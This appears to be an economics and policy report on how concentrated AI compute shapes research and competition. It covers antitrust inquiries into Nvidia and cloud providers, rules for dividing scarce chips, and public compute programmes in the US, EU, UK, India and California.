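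Researchers who are short of compute seem to give up their unusual projects first. If AI researchers behave the same way, universities with few GPUs will do less research, and their projects will be more cautious and more alike. The sample isn't enough to confirm this, because its largest fields were materials research and biophysics. Its researchers could also choose their own topics, which employees of AI companies usually can't.

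#### The first university computers, 1950–1970

*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) studies the arrival of the first digital computers at 184 American universities. The machines were so expensive that similar universities got them years apart. New York University installed its first UNIVAC I in 1952, and the University of Chicago installed the same model in 1958. Researchers could hardly use a computer at another university, so the study compares universities that had one with universities still waiting. Within each university, it also compares subjects that had relied heavily on manual calculation before 1945 with subjects that had not.

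Ten years after a computer arrived, output in calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences had grown about 15% more than in the others. In the social sciences, the difference was 10%. Researchers did more simulation and work on methods, and a smaller share of their work was empirical. Computers shifted the balance of research, but subjects that used little calculation also grew.

The two findings are compatible. Computers drew researchers towards problems that needed calculation, and extra supercomputer time let them try more unusual problems of that kind. Both studies suggest that access to compute affects the direction of research, which makes the same claim about AI more plausible. But a university computer in 1958 served the whole campus, and neither study shows what happens when a few companies own most of the compute and also sell the results.

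### Other explanations for the same pattern

Researchers may have moved to industry for higher pay rather than for access to compute. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, compared with about 21% in 2004. If most of them left for the salary, giving universities more chips would not bring large-scale research back.

Pay and resources are hard to separate, though. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that when the American military cut funding for university research in the 1970s, early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Losing research money can drive people out, and losing access to compute might do the same. Shazeer's departure from Google fits this, but it is one case, and he may have had other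 reasons.

*Companies hold the data.* Access to data can change research. Nagaraj and Tranchero studied American economists as the Census Bureau opened secure centres for its confidential data in more places. They found that access helped the economists publish more in leading journals, and that government documents cited their work more often. In AI, the data explanation is probably strongest for adapting models to users, because companies have millions of private conversations to learn from. It is weaker for pre-training, which relies heavily on public text.

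The most serious alternative to the view that concentrated compute has steered AI research is that large-scale methods simply work best. In that case, companies chose the right direction and compute only determined who could follow it. Competing laboratories in several countries have settled on similar methods, but this could be because those methods are the best or because the laboratories all use similar chips and copy whatever has already worked. Testing this would require giving other methods a comparable amount of compute, and the organisations that could do so have the least reason to. There is therefore currently no way to know how much good research the field has missed.

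Funding can change what scientists study. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won American government grants with similar scientists who did not, and found that the winners' papers moved closer to the topic of the grant after funding. The shift was largest for an agency that deliberately recruits newcomers to clean-energy research, and smaller for general calls. Free cloud credits for universities are also a kind of funding, so they might have a similar effect. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that dependence on a few providers may steer research towards topics that suit their platforms, but he doesn't measure this. The energy study suggests that credits without a set topic would steer research less than a targeted programme.

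### Does scarcity lead to better methods?

Many people think a shortage of compute helps outsiders by forcing them to find methods that use less of it. DeepSeek is the usual example, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the company's work on restricted chips as proof that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits.

The worked example gives this view some support, but less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher finds a way to do project A with fewer GPU-months. Before the discovery, the best result was 50 for the laboratory that pays 0.03 and 32 for the one that pays 0.08. The table shows how much the discovery adds to each.

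| GPU-months that project A now needs | Gain at 0.03 | Gain at 0.08 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 15 | 8 |
| 300 | 21 | 24 |
| 100 | 27 | 40 |

Suppose a laboratory with cheap compute is doing project A, and one with expensive compute is doing project B instead. A moderate reduction in the compute A needs is worth more to the first laboratory, because it is already doing A. The second gains more only if the reduction is large enough to make A much better than B. Scarce compute therefore encourages laboratories to look for radical savings, while the largest developers have plenty of reason to make smaller ones.

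China's experience after the American chip controls of October 2022 is the best available test of how access to compute affects the direction of research. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for work on efficiency, such as compressing models, running them on phones or adapting them by changing only a few parameters. They counted contributions from Chinese and American institutions each quarter. After the controls, China's count rose relative to America's in several of these areas.

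The comparison fits the idea that scarcity redirects research but doesn't establish it, because it uses numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's output, and China's AI research was growing quickly overall. If Chinese researchers published more about everything, they would also have published more about efficiency. A better measure would compare the share of Chinese papers that are about efficiency, before and after October 2022, with the American share.

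Companies with a lot of compute can also widen the choices of people without any by publishing what they make. In July 2021 Google DeepMind used its AlphaFold2 system to predict the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins and put them in a free database, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. Finding one structure in the laboratory had often taken months or years. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development had not shifted in the same way. Concentrated compute moved scientists towards neglected problems in this case, but only because DeepMind gave the results away. Open-weight models help university researchers in a similar way.

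### Research that outsiders can no longer do

Groups without large amounts of compute can still study small models, efficient methods and applications, but Marciniak argues that they may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about frontier systems.

If a company says its model scores 90% on a test, anyone with access to the model can cheaply run the test again. Checking a claim about why a model is good costs much more. To find out whether one design choice in DeepSeek's V3 helped, a researcher would have to train the model twice, once with that choice and once without. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost about $11 million. On four GPUs like DeepSeek's, one run would take about 80 years.

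Researchers can try the same comparison on a smaller model. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four academic GPUs could train a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days, a larger model than many academics had assumed they could train. But V3 has 671 times as many parameters, and an effect that appears in a small model may be absent or much weaker in a large one. In that case, outsiders have to trust the company, which has an interest in making its methods look good and its spending look necessary.

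Concentrated compute can also distort what researchers believe about how much compute matters. If only large companies can test whether scaling up is better than a cheaper alternative, the evidence comes from companies that have already invested billions in scaling up. They have good reason to find out the answer but no obligation to publish it, and a result showing that a rival could do the same work with a tenth of the chips would be especially awkward to publish.

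Research on finished models is less affected by the shortage of chips, but it depends on the developer's permission. Marciniak points out that a company can restrict research through its terms of service and suspend a researcher's account. Open-weight models avoid this problem, though a group with four GPUs can't run the largest ones.

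## Competition law and duties to give access

Startups that can't find short contracts and laboratories that rent from their competitors both depend on decisions that compute owners make in private. Competition law limits some of those decisions. Courts and regulators can use it to stop a company from buying a rival, strike out a contract term, or order a powerful company to deal fairly with its customers. It can't produce more chips, and American law doesn't forbid companies from being large or charging high prices.

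The OECD found in a 2025 study that competition enforcement on AI compute in its member countries had been limited, though some investigations were under way. The competition authorities of the G7 countries met in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss the inputs to AI, as France's Autorité de la concurrence (2026) announced in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit*.

### Mergers and investments

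A company that wants to buy a sizeable business usually has to notify competition authorities first, and they can block the purchase or attach conditions. This review doesn't cover influence that a company gained by building its own assets, such as Google's fleet of TPUs.

The OECD warns that a company can also expand through partnerships and "acqui-hires" that fall below the thresholds for notifying competition authorities. In an acqui-hire, a large company hires a startup's staff, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying the startup. Nvidia's deal with the chip startup Groq may be an example. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, and Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer later moved to Nvidia, but Groq stayed a separate company. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion, and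 *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4% As DOJ Probes Whether $20B Groq Deal Dodges* (International Business Times Australia) puts it at $20 billion. Both articles cite press reports that the US Justice Department is examining whether the companies chose this structure to limit antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia responds that Groq still runs and funds its own cloud business.

The US Justice Department is also asking about Nvidia's outright purchases, two unnamed people told Reuters (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Officials have asked whether Nvidia could use the site to harm its rivals. They have also looked at Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps AI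 chips run more efficiently. Run:ai was too small for the EU's notification rules, so the European Commission could review that purchase in 2024 only because Italy referred it. The Commission approved it without conditions.

Minority stakes are harder to judge because they can help one developer and hurt another. In the earlier worked example, a provider that owned a large enough part of a rival had no reason to refuse it chips. The same stake gives the provider a reason to refuse other developers. Suppose a cloud provider has no AI models but owns 27% of developer X. Developer Y loses $8 of sales for each GPU-hour it can't rent, and half of those sales go to X, which has the chips to serve them. At a 60% margin, the provider's share of X's gain is 0.27 × 0.5 × $8 × 0.60, or $0.65 per GPU-hour. The provider loses nothing by refusing Y if another customer rents the chip at once. Banning the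 stake would remove this motive, but it would also remove the provider's reason to treat X well.

### Exclusive contracts and tied sales

Authorities can forbid terms that bind a customer to one supplier, such as Microsoft's original exclusivity over OpenAI's cloud spending. They can also act against tying, in which a seller offers a product, or better terms on it, only to customers who buy another.

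According to people who spoke to Reuters, the Justice Department has explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. An extra allocation is harder to judge than a discount because it has no stated price. Authorities can test a discount by asking whether an equally efficient rival could match it without selling at a loss. If each additional GPU earned a customer $10,000 more than it cost (an illustrative figure), a promise of 4,000 extra GPUs would be worth $40 million, and a rival maker of networking equipment would have to undercut Nvidia by that much to win the order. The promise would cost Nvidia almost nothing, since during a shortage it can sell every GPU anyway.

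The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden. In November, Semafor cited two administration officials in reporting an antitrust investigation of the company but didn't say what it covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. This is probably the same inquiry. Nvidia's financing of neoclouds could also expose it to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing and may end without a lawsuit.

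Reuters reported in December 2024 that the European Commission had asked Nvidia's customers and rivals about bundling, but a questionnaire is not a formal case. France has gone further. Its inquiry into Nvidia became public with a raid in September 2023, and in July 2026 the regulator said it was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Boursorama's *L'enquête de l'Autorité française de la concurrence sur Nvidia touche à sa fin* explains that the investigators then had to either close the case or issue a statement of objections, which sets out the accusations. Nvidia could reply to a statement of objections before the authority's board ruled. Nearly three years after the raid, the regulator had made no formal accusation, and Nvidia had replaced the H100 with the Blackwell generation.

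A formal accusation can also take more than a decade to resolve. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, mainly for rebates that rewarded computer makers for buying all or nearly all of their processors from Intel. In 2024 the EU's highest court rejected the Commission's case on the rebates.

A ban on exclusivity would do little about long take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic is free to rent from any supplier, but it has already promised hundreds of billions of dollars to particular ones. A small developer that has promised its whole budget to one provider can't afford another, even if its contract allows it. Authorities could limit the length of contracts, but neoclouds borrow against long contracts to buy chips, so a strict limit could reduce supply.

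### Switching fees and technical barriers

Hold-up depends on how expensive it is to leave a provider, so a rule that makes leaving cheaper weakens it. Cloud providers have usually let customers move data in for free but charged an "egress fee" to move it out. *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, describes a startup that begins on free credits, builds its product with one provider's tools and then finds it expensive to leave.

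The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud contracts since September 2025. It limits switching charges to the provider's cost until 12 January 2027, when it bans them. Contracts can't require more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch, and providers must help customers move.

Britain has relied mostly on pressuring cloud companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended an inquiry in July 2025, concluding that competition in cloud services was "not working well" and proposing further investigations of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. The CMA had not opened those investigations by October 2026. By then both companies had removed data-transfer fees for customers who switch and had begun connecting their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's,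 according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

The CMA said AWS and Microsoft could do more, and CNA's *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* reports that the regulator is keeping a full investigation under review. Microsoft welcomed what it called an acknowledgement that its cloud position doesn't justify designation, which would let the CMA impose rules on it. Microsoft's description goes further than the CMA's decision to wait.

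The CMA is instead proposing to designate Microsoft in business software, and has to decide by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). One concern, according to the CMA's press release, is whether Microsoft's licences limit customers' choice of which cloud to run its software on. This matters much more to an ordinary company with thousands of Windows machines than to a laboratory training models.

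The British test would also be hard to apply to AI chips. A company must have "substantial and entrenched market power", a position of strategic significance and turnover above a set level, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026). In Microsoft's case, the CMA asked whether that power would last another five years. A cloud provider may have great power over a developer during a two-year shortage but lose it when new data centres open, so it could fall outside the test when its customers most need protection.

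Data-transfer fees are small compared with a frontier developer's other costs. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, a startup would pay $5,000 to move 100 terabytes to another provider, and a laboratory would pay $1 million to move 20 petabytes, which is less than Anthropic has committed to pay Google per hour on average. Anthropic's main barriers to switching are the work of adapting its software to other chips and the money it owes under its contracts. The Data Act leaves the contractual barrier largely in place because it doesn't treat penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges. A right to switch also doesn't help a developer when no other provider has chips to rent.

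### What a duty not to discriminate would cover

A duty not to discriminate directly targets foreclosure. A weak version requires a provider to offer the same terms to all outside customers in the same position. A strong version also requires it to treat its own AI teams like outside customers. The strong version would forbid Microsoft's practice of giving new GPUs to its own applications and researchers before Azure's customers, while the weak version would allow it.

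The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed duties to give access in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that several layers of the AI industry resemble railways, electricity and telephone networks, which American law has long regulated as services that everyone needs and few can duplicate. Their proposals include non-discrimination rules and separation of businesses. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator applies the same approach to cloud, with neutrality requirements and a duty to make services work together. Sitaraman directs the centre, so the two proposals are not independent. The centre also writes that the FTC found hyperscalers favouring large companies they had invested in over smaller startups when allocating scarce chips.

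Of the large jurisdictions, the EU is closest to imposing a duty to give access on cloud companies. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In June 2026 it preliminarily found that both should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the Act's user and revenue thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). AWS has about 30% of the European cloud market and Azure 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

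The decision was still pending in early December. On 30 November, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that the Commission would designate both services within weeks (CNA, *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*). The companies would then have six months to comply (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*). AWS says the European market is already competitive and the new duties would overlap with existing law, including the Data Act. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growth.

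Designation may help AI developers less than it appears to. The Act already limits self-preferencing, but the main ban concerns how a gatekeeper ranks its own products against others, for example in search results, and wasn't written to govern who gets scarce chips. Reuters' sources said AWS and Azure would also face new conditions but declined to describe them. Unless those conditions cover capacity, a provider could comply fully and still tell a rival that it has no GPUs left.

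#### China's conditions on Nvidia

Nvidia already has a non-discrimination duty in China. In April 2020 China's market regulator attached seven conditions, two of them secret, when it approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose technology connects thousands of processors. The public conditions require Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and to stay compatible with competitors' products, according to Boursorama's *Selon un député, Nvidia a accepté de conserver ses technologies clés*.

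The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. Nine months later, it issued a preliminary ruling that Nvidia had broken both competition law and the conditions. Nvidia says the ruling concerns its compliance with American export controls, which forced it to sell weaker products in China. The regulator had not announced a final ruling by December 2026.

If Nvidia's account is right, China is accusing the company of discrimination that the US government required. A merger condition can also serve aims that have little to do with fair access. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said in December that, to get approval, Nvidia had agreed not to transfer critical technology to the United States. He was relaying closed testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, and Nvidia declined to comment.

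### Dividing too few chips

A rule to treat everyone equally doesn't specify how to divide chips when there aren't enough. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips. Its own AI teams want 80,000, and developers A, B and C want 60,000, 10,000 and 5,000, for a total of 155,000. The table shows three ways to divide the chips, with some figures rounded.

| Rule | Provider (wants 80,000) | A (wants 60,000) | B (wants 10,000) | C (wants 5,000) |
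| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider serves itself first, outsiders share the rest in proportion | 80,000 | 16,000 | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| Everyone gets the same fraction of their request (pro rata) | 51,600 | 38,700 | 6,500 | 3,200 |
| Small requests in full, the rest split equally | 42,500 | 42,500 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The weak version of the duty permits the allocation in the first row, because A, B and C all get the same 27% of what they asked for. The other two rows satisfy the strong version but favour different developers. Under pro-rata sharing everyone gets about 65%, so a training run planned for 100 days on a full allocation would take about 155. Serving small requests first lets B and C finish on time. A also gets more chips than under pro-rata sharing, and only the provider gets fewer, by about 9,100.

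Customers can manipulate both rules. Under pro-rata sharing, A could claim to need 120,000 chips, which would raise its allocation from 38,700 to 55,800, nearly all it wants, and cut B's from 6,500 to 4,700. Making customers pay for the chips they receive wouldn't deter this, because A would use them all. Deterring it would require charging customers for every chip they request, a risk only rich developers could take.

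A gains nothing by exaggerating its request under the rule that serves small requests first. But it could have six subsidiaries ask for 10,000 chips each. All six would get their full request, and the provider would be left with 25,000. The regulator would therefore have to know which customers have the same owner. It would also have to check the provider's own request, since the provider could exaggerate too.

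The duty could also require providers to allocate chips in the order of requests, as Nvidia says it does. The provider would then get 25,000 chips if the outsiders asked first, and 80,000 if it asked first, leaving at most 20,000 for the next customer. This would favor companies that can forecast their needs years ahead, which most startups can't.

An auction would treat every bidder alike and give developers no reason to request chips they can't pay for. But it would favour developers with the most money, and when the provider's own teams win, the provider pays itself. The provider might also raise its rivals' costs by bidding more than the chips are worth to it.

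All these rules treat chips as identical. A provider could give a rival its full share but split it across five buildings with slow connections between them, or deliver it three months late. To work, a duty to give access would have to cover location, networking and delivery dates as well as the number of chips. It would also have to define when customers are in the same position. A provider can reasonably charge less to someone who commits for six years than to someone who wants two months, so a startup with an unusual request might gain little from the duty.

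### Separating cloud from AI development

Separation would forbid a company to own both a large cloud business and a developer that competes with its customers. Regulators wouldn't have to police every allocation, because the provider would no longer profit when a rival developer lost sales. There is an American precedent in a 1906 law that barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, since a railway that also owned mines could deny wagons to other mines.

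Separating cloud companies from their AI laboratories would not end the chip shortage. If Google had to sell Google DeepMind, the laboratory would become another customer for chips, and total demand would not change. A separate cloud company would probably rent to whoever paid the most or signed the longest contract, which would help Anthropic more than a startup. The cloud company could also still exploit customers who can't leave. Separation would not affect Nvidia either, unless the law also covered stakes in developers and neoclouds.

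A strict separation law could remove capacity that rivals now use. It would have barred SpaceX from leasing capacity to its competitor Anthropic unless SpaceX first sold its AI business. Legislators could exempt companies below a certain size, but SpaceX might not qualify because it has one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips.

#### Are integrated firms more efficient?

Spengler's result about successive monopolies is a standard economic argument for letting one company own successive stages of production. Suppose an AI service sells 100 − P units at price P, and the compute for each unit costs 20. A single company that owns both the cloud and the model earns most at a price of 60, where it sells 40 units. If the cloud and the model instead belong to two separate monopolies, the cloud company does best by charging 60 per unit for compute, and the developer then does best by charging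 customers 80. Customers pay more and buy only 20 units, and the two companies together earn 1,200 instead of 1,600.

The loss disappears if chips are scarce enough. With compute for only 15 units, both the single company and the pair would sell 15 units at a price of 85, so the split would affect only how the money is divided. Even without a shortage, the cloud company could remove the second markup by charging 20 per unit plus a fixed fee. The example also assumes a monopoly at both stages, but in practice several companies sell cloud services and AI models.

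Integration may have technical benefits too. Google's researchers can tell its chip designers what future models will need, and the designers can tell them what future chips will do well. But separate companies can cooperate this way by contract, as OpenAI did when it designed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom. Separation would have some drawbacks, which nobody has measured. It would also be hard to reverse, so it makes sense as a remedy only after lighter duties have failed.

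### Would companies build less?

Duties to share may discourage companies from building data centres. Suppose a provider's margin is $2.50 an hour on a chip used for its own products and $1.50 on a chip it rents out (illustrative figures). If the provider in the table serves itself first, its 100,000 chips earn $230,000 an hour. This would be 12% lower (about $202,000) under pro-rata sharing and 16% lower if small requests were served first. Some barely profitable projects would no longer be worth building.

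A more serious danger is that companies would stop renting out chips. Under pro-rata sharing, the provider would need 155,000 chips to keep 80,000 for itself. It could instead build 80,000 and rent out none, as Meta largely did until recently. Developers would then lose even the 20,000 chips they had when the provider served itself first. This is a reason to avoid any strong duty that a company can escape by leaving the rental market.

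Supporters can reply that a non-discrimination duty doesn't cap rental prices, so a provider still earns the market price on every chip it gives up. The 12% loss comes entirely from the assumption that its own products earn more per chip. A regulator could also reserve a fixed share of large new clusters for outsiders and announce this before construction so that builders could plan for it. Lighter duties probably have little effect on investment. Amazon and Microsoft gave up their switching fees in Britain without a formal order, and they probably wouldn't have done so if those fees had paid for their data centres. But giving up fees isn't evidence of what they would do if they had to give up chips.

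### Layers that one authority can't reach

These remedies apply mainly to cloud companies and Nvidia, but Akimitsu finds the greatest concentration further up the supply chain. He argues that antitrust can't reach advanced packaging, lithography and mineral refining because they are under foreign or state control, and that export controls and industrial policy are the only tools left.

Authorities often regulate foreign companies that sell in their territory. China imposed conditions on an American company's purchase of an Israeli one, and nearly all the EU's cases on cloud concern American companies. The lithography company ASML is Dutch, so EU competition law applies to it. An authority could act if ASML refused to sell to one chip factory in order to help another.

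Competition law can't end a monopoly that a company earned lawfully and hasn't abused. No order could create a second supplier of the machines ASML makes. The same is largely true of TSMC's packaging, although an authority could object if TSMC penalised customers for trying a competitor. Chinese gallium is a different case because the Chinese government itself restricts exports.

Cooperation helps competition authorities with the cases they share. France, the Commission and the Justice Department could compare what they learn about Nvidia's sales terms, within the limits of their confidentiality rules. For problems that no case can fix, the OECD suggests that competition authorities press their governments to support open-source technology and public compute.

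## Public and subsidised compute

Public compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and allocates by public rules. Competition law can change how companies share out their chips, but public compute lets a government set capacity aside for users such as universities. The government can buy a supercomputer, reserve time in a private data centre or pay part of a user's bill. The last option lowers the user's price, but a private company keeps the chips.

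### What the compute is for

Governments fund compute for several reasons, and a programme that suits one of them may fail another.

Independent researchers need many small grants, plus a few large enough to test a claim about a big model. Marciniak adds that they should be able to do this work without depending on the companies they are evaluating.

Small companies need chips within days, may want to keep their results secret, and must keep running a model for customers after training it. A programme that awards computing time twice a year and expects publications is of little use to them.

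A country's independence depends mainly on who controls the computers it uses and whether a foreign government could cut off access to them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. Open-weight models are a fallback, but Gomes points out that running a foreign model cheaply doesn't give a country the ability to train one.

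A public frontier developer would need a very large cluster for itself, for years, along with the staff and data to use it.

Widening access to compute and checking frontier companies' claims compete for the same public chips. Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI machine, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It could provide 1,362 research groups with four chips each, or use all its chips for one large model. Four chips is about what a typical academic already has, so the even split would help groups that have none but do little for anyone who wants to check a frontier company's claims.

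### The main programmes

The US, the EU, the UK, India and California have each chosen a different design. The table is current to early December 2026, except for the Indian figures, which are from 2025.

| Programme | Size | Price to users | Who allocates | Largest grant | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | No fleet of its own; uses partners' machines | Free | The National Science Foundation (NSF) and partners | Depends on the partner | Pilot becoming permanent, without a law behind it |
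| EU AI factories | 19 sites; the largest machine has about 24,000 H100e | Free for research and small AI companies | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body | About 4.6 million GPU-hours on one machine | Running |
| EU AI gigafactories | At least 25,000 or 40,000 H100e each at first | Not yet set | Public buyers for their share, operators for the rest | Not yet set | Bidding open |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus smaller machines | Free | Government and its research funder | Depends on the call | Running; twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 |
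| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs | Subsidised, about ₹65 (75 cents) an hour on average | The Mission | 4,096 GPUs for six months | Running |
| California's CalCompute | None yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |

#### The United States

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, according to Government Executive (2026). Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre, which will train users and build a single website for applications. The award can't pay for new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could all be spent on compute, it would rent only about 400 H100s for five years at $2 per GPU-hour.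 The task force that designed NAIRR had asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

In 2026, senators reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Until Congress passes it, NAIRR depends on NSF's annual budget and on what its partners choose to contribute.

#### The European Union

EuroHPC buys supercomputers jointly with European governments and runs the AI factories, which add support services and training to those machines. The EU's space agency, EUSPA (2026), puts total investment in these at around €10 billion for 2021–2027. LUMI, the Finnish site, describes a "Playground" for beginners, with access in two working days, and a "Fast Lane" for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days. Larger requests go to a selection group with fixed deadlines. Other companies can pay for what they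 use.

The Y Combinator startup that needed 120 GPUs for two months would use about 176,000 GPU-hours, which is still too many for the Fast Lane. It would have to wait for an application deadline, though a European startup would pay nothing if its application succeeded. Adra (2025), an industry association, put the share of EuroHPC's time open to companies at up to 30%.

The gigafactories are meant to be much larger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite companies to build seven (four medium and three large) in two phases. Public authorities will sign contracts to buy computing time for five years but won't own the gigafactories, and the companies will pay for construction, electricity and staff. The EU will contribute at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match that contribution.

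National budget constraints have slowed the plan. Eighteen of the 27 member states pledged about €3 billion in total and the other nine pledged nothing, according to Politico reporting cited in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget and didn't want to commit to a large reservation in advance. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 to let governments finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The deadline for the large sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

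#### India and California

In India, private cloud companies own the GPUs, and the government covers up to 40% of the rental cost for approved users. California doesn't yet have a public cluster. Its 2025 act on frontier AI created a group to plan one, called CalCompute, but didn't provide the money to build it.

### How large are these clusters?

OpenAI had access to an estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. The next table compares that capacity with public machines and estimates how long each would take to train a model if used for nothing else. One column is based on DeepSeek's V3 run, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and the other on a run of 10^26 operations, a size the largest companies had exceeded by 2025.

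The times for the larger run assume that each chip works at a fifth of the H100's 8-bit peak, or about 400 trillion operations per second, because much of the arithmetic in training uses numbers longer than 8 bits and chips spend time waiting for data.

| Cluster | H100e | Share of OpenAI's compute | Run like V3 | Run of 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 0.3% | 21 days | 18 months |
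| JUPITER (Germany), the largest AI factory machine | 24,000 | 1.4% | 5 days | 4 months |
| Medium gigafactory, phase 1 | 25,000 | 1.4% | 5 days | 4 months |
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 | 40,000 | 2.3% | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 | 100,000 | 5.7% | 28 hours | 4 weeks |

If each of India's 38,000 GPUs counted as one H100 equivalent, they would total about 2.2% of OpenAI's compute. But they are of several types and belong to several companies, so they can't train one model together. NAIRR and CalCompute have no clusters of their own to compare.

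The training times are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that a run speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. They also leave out the experiments that come before a final run.

The bigger obstacle is that many users share public machines. EuroHPC's rules for large requests, as reproduced by the funding-call site Granted AI, let a project on MareNostrum 5 in Spain ask for up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours, enough for the V3 run one and a half times over. But the project can use only 339,000 GPU-hours a month, equal to about 460 GPUs running continuously. At that pace, the V3 run would take eight months instead of DeepSeek's 57 days, so a team could train only one such model a year and would learn slowly from its mistakes.

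#### How much of a gigafactory is public?

The seven gigafactories would have at least 220,000 H100e in phase 1, or 13% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Most of that would go to commercial customers. In phase 1, the EU offers €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, so with matching national money the public budget is about €2 billion over five years. At an illustrative €2 per H100e-hour, that would buy a billion hours, or about 23,000 H100e running continuously. The public share would therefore be around a tenth of the capacity, slightly less than JUPITER's. It could be smaller, since the tender is for managed services, which usually cost more than bare chips.

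The European Commission hopes the whole AI gigafactory plan will bring in €30 billion of public and private money, but only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments haven't agreed. OpenAI alone had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The sites have up to 18 months to open after contracts are signed in 2027, so some may not open until late 2028 or later. By then, the largest developers will probably have far more compute than they do now.

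No programme in the table is currently large enough to support a public frontier developer. The EU came closest to trying with its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offered one project up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). If the whole fleet were equivalent to 50,000 H100s (an illustrative figure), the full 2.5% would be 1,250, enough to finish a training run like DeepSeek-V3's in about three months. The winner could train a good model that way, but not one that competes with the best.

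### What public machines have produced

The best-known early result is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it over about three and a half months in 2022 on 384 Nvidia A100s in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BLOOM worked in 46 human languages, and anyone could download it. It was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier.

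In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens of text, using up to 4,096 chips of the public supercomputer Alps. By a common estimate, training such a model takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations in total. That is about 16 times what BLOOM used and about a sixteenth of a run of 10^26 operations.

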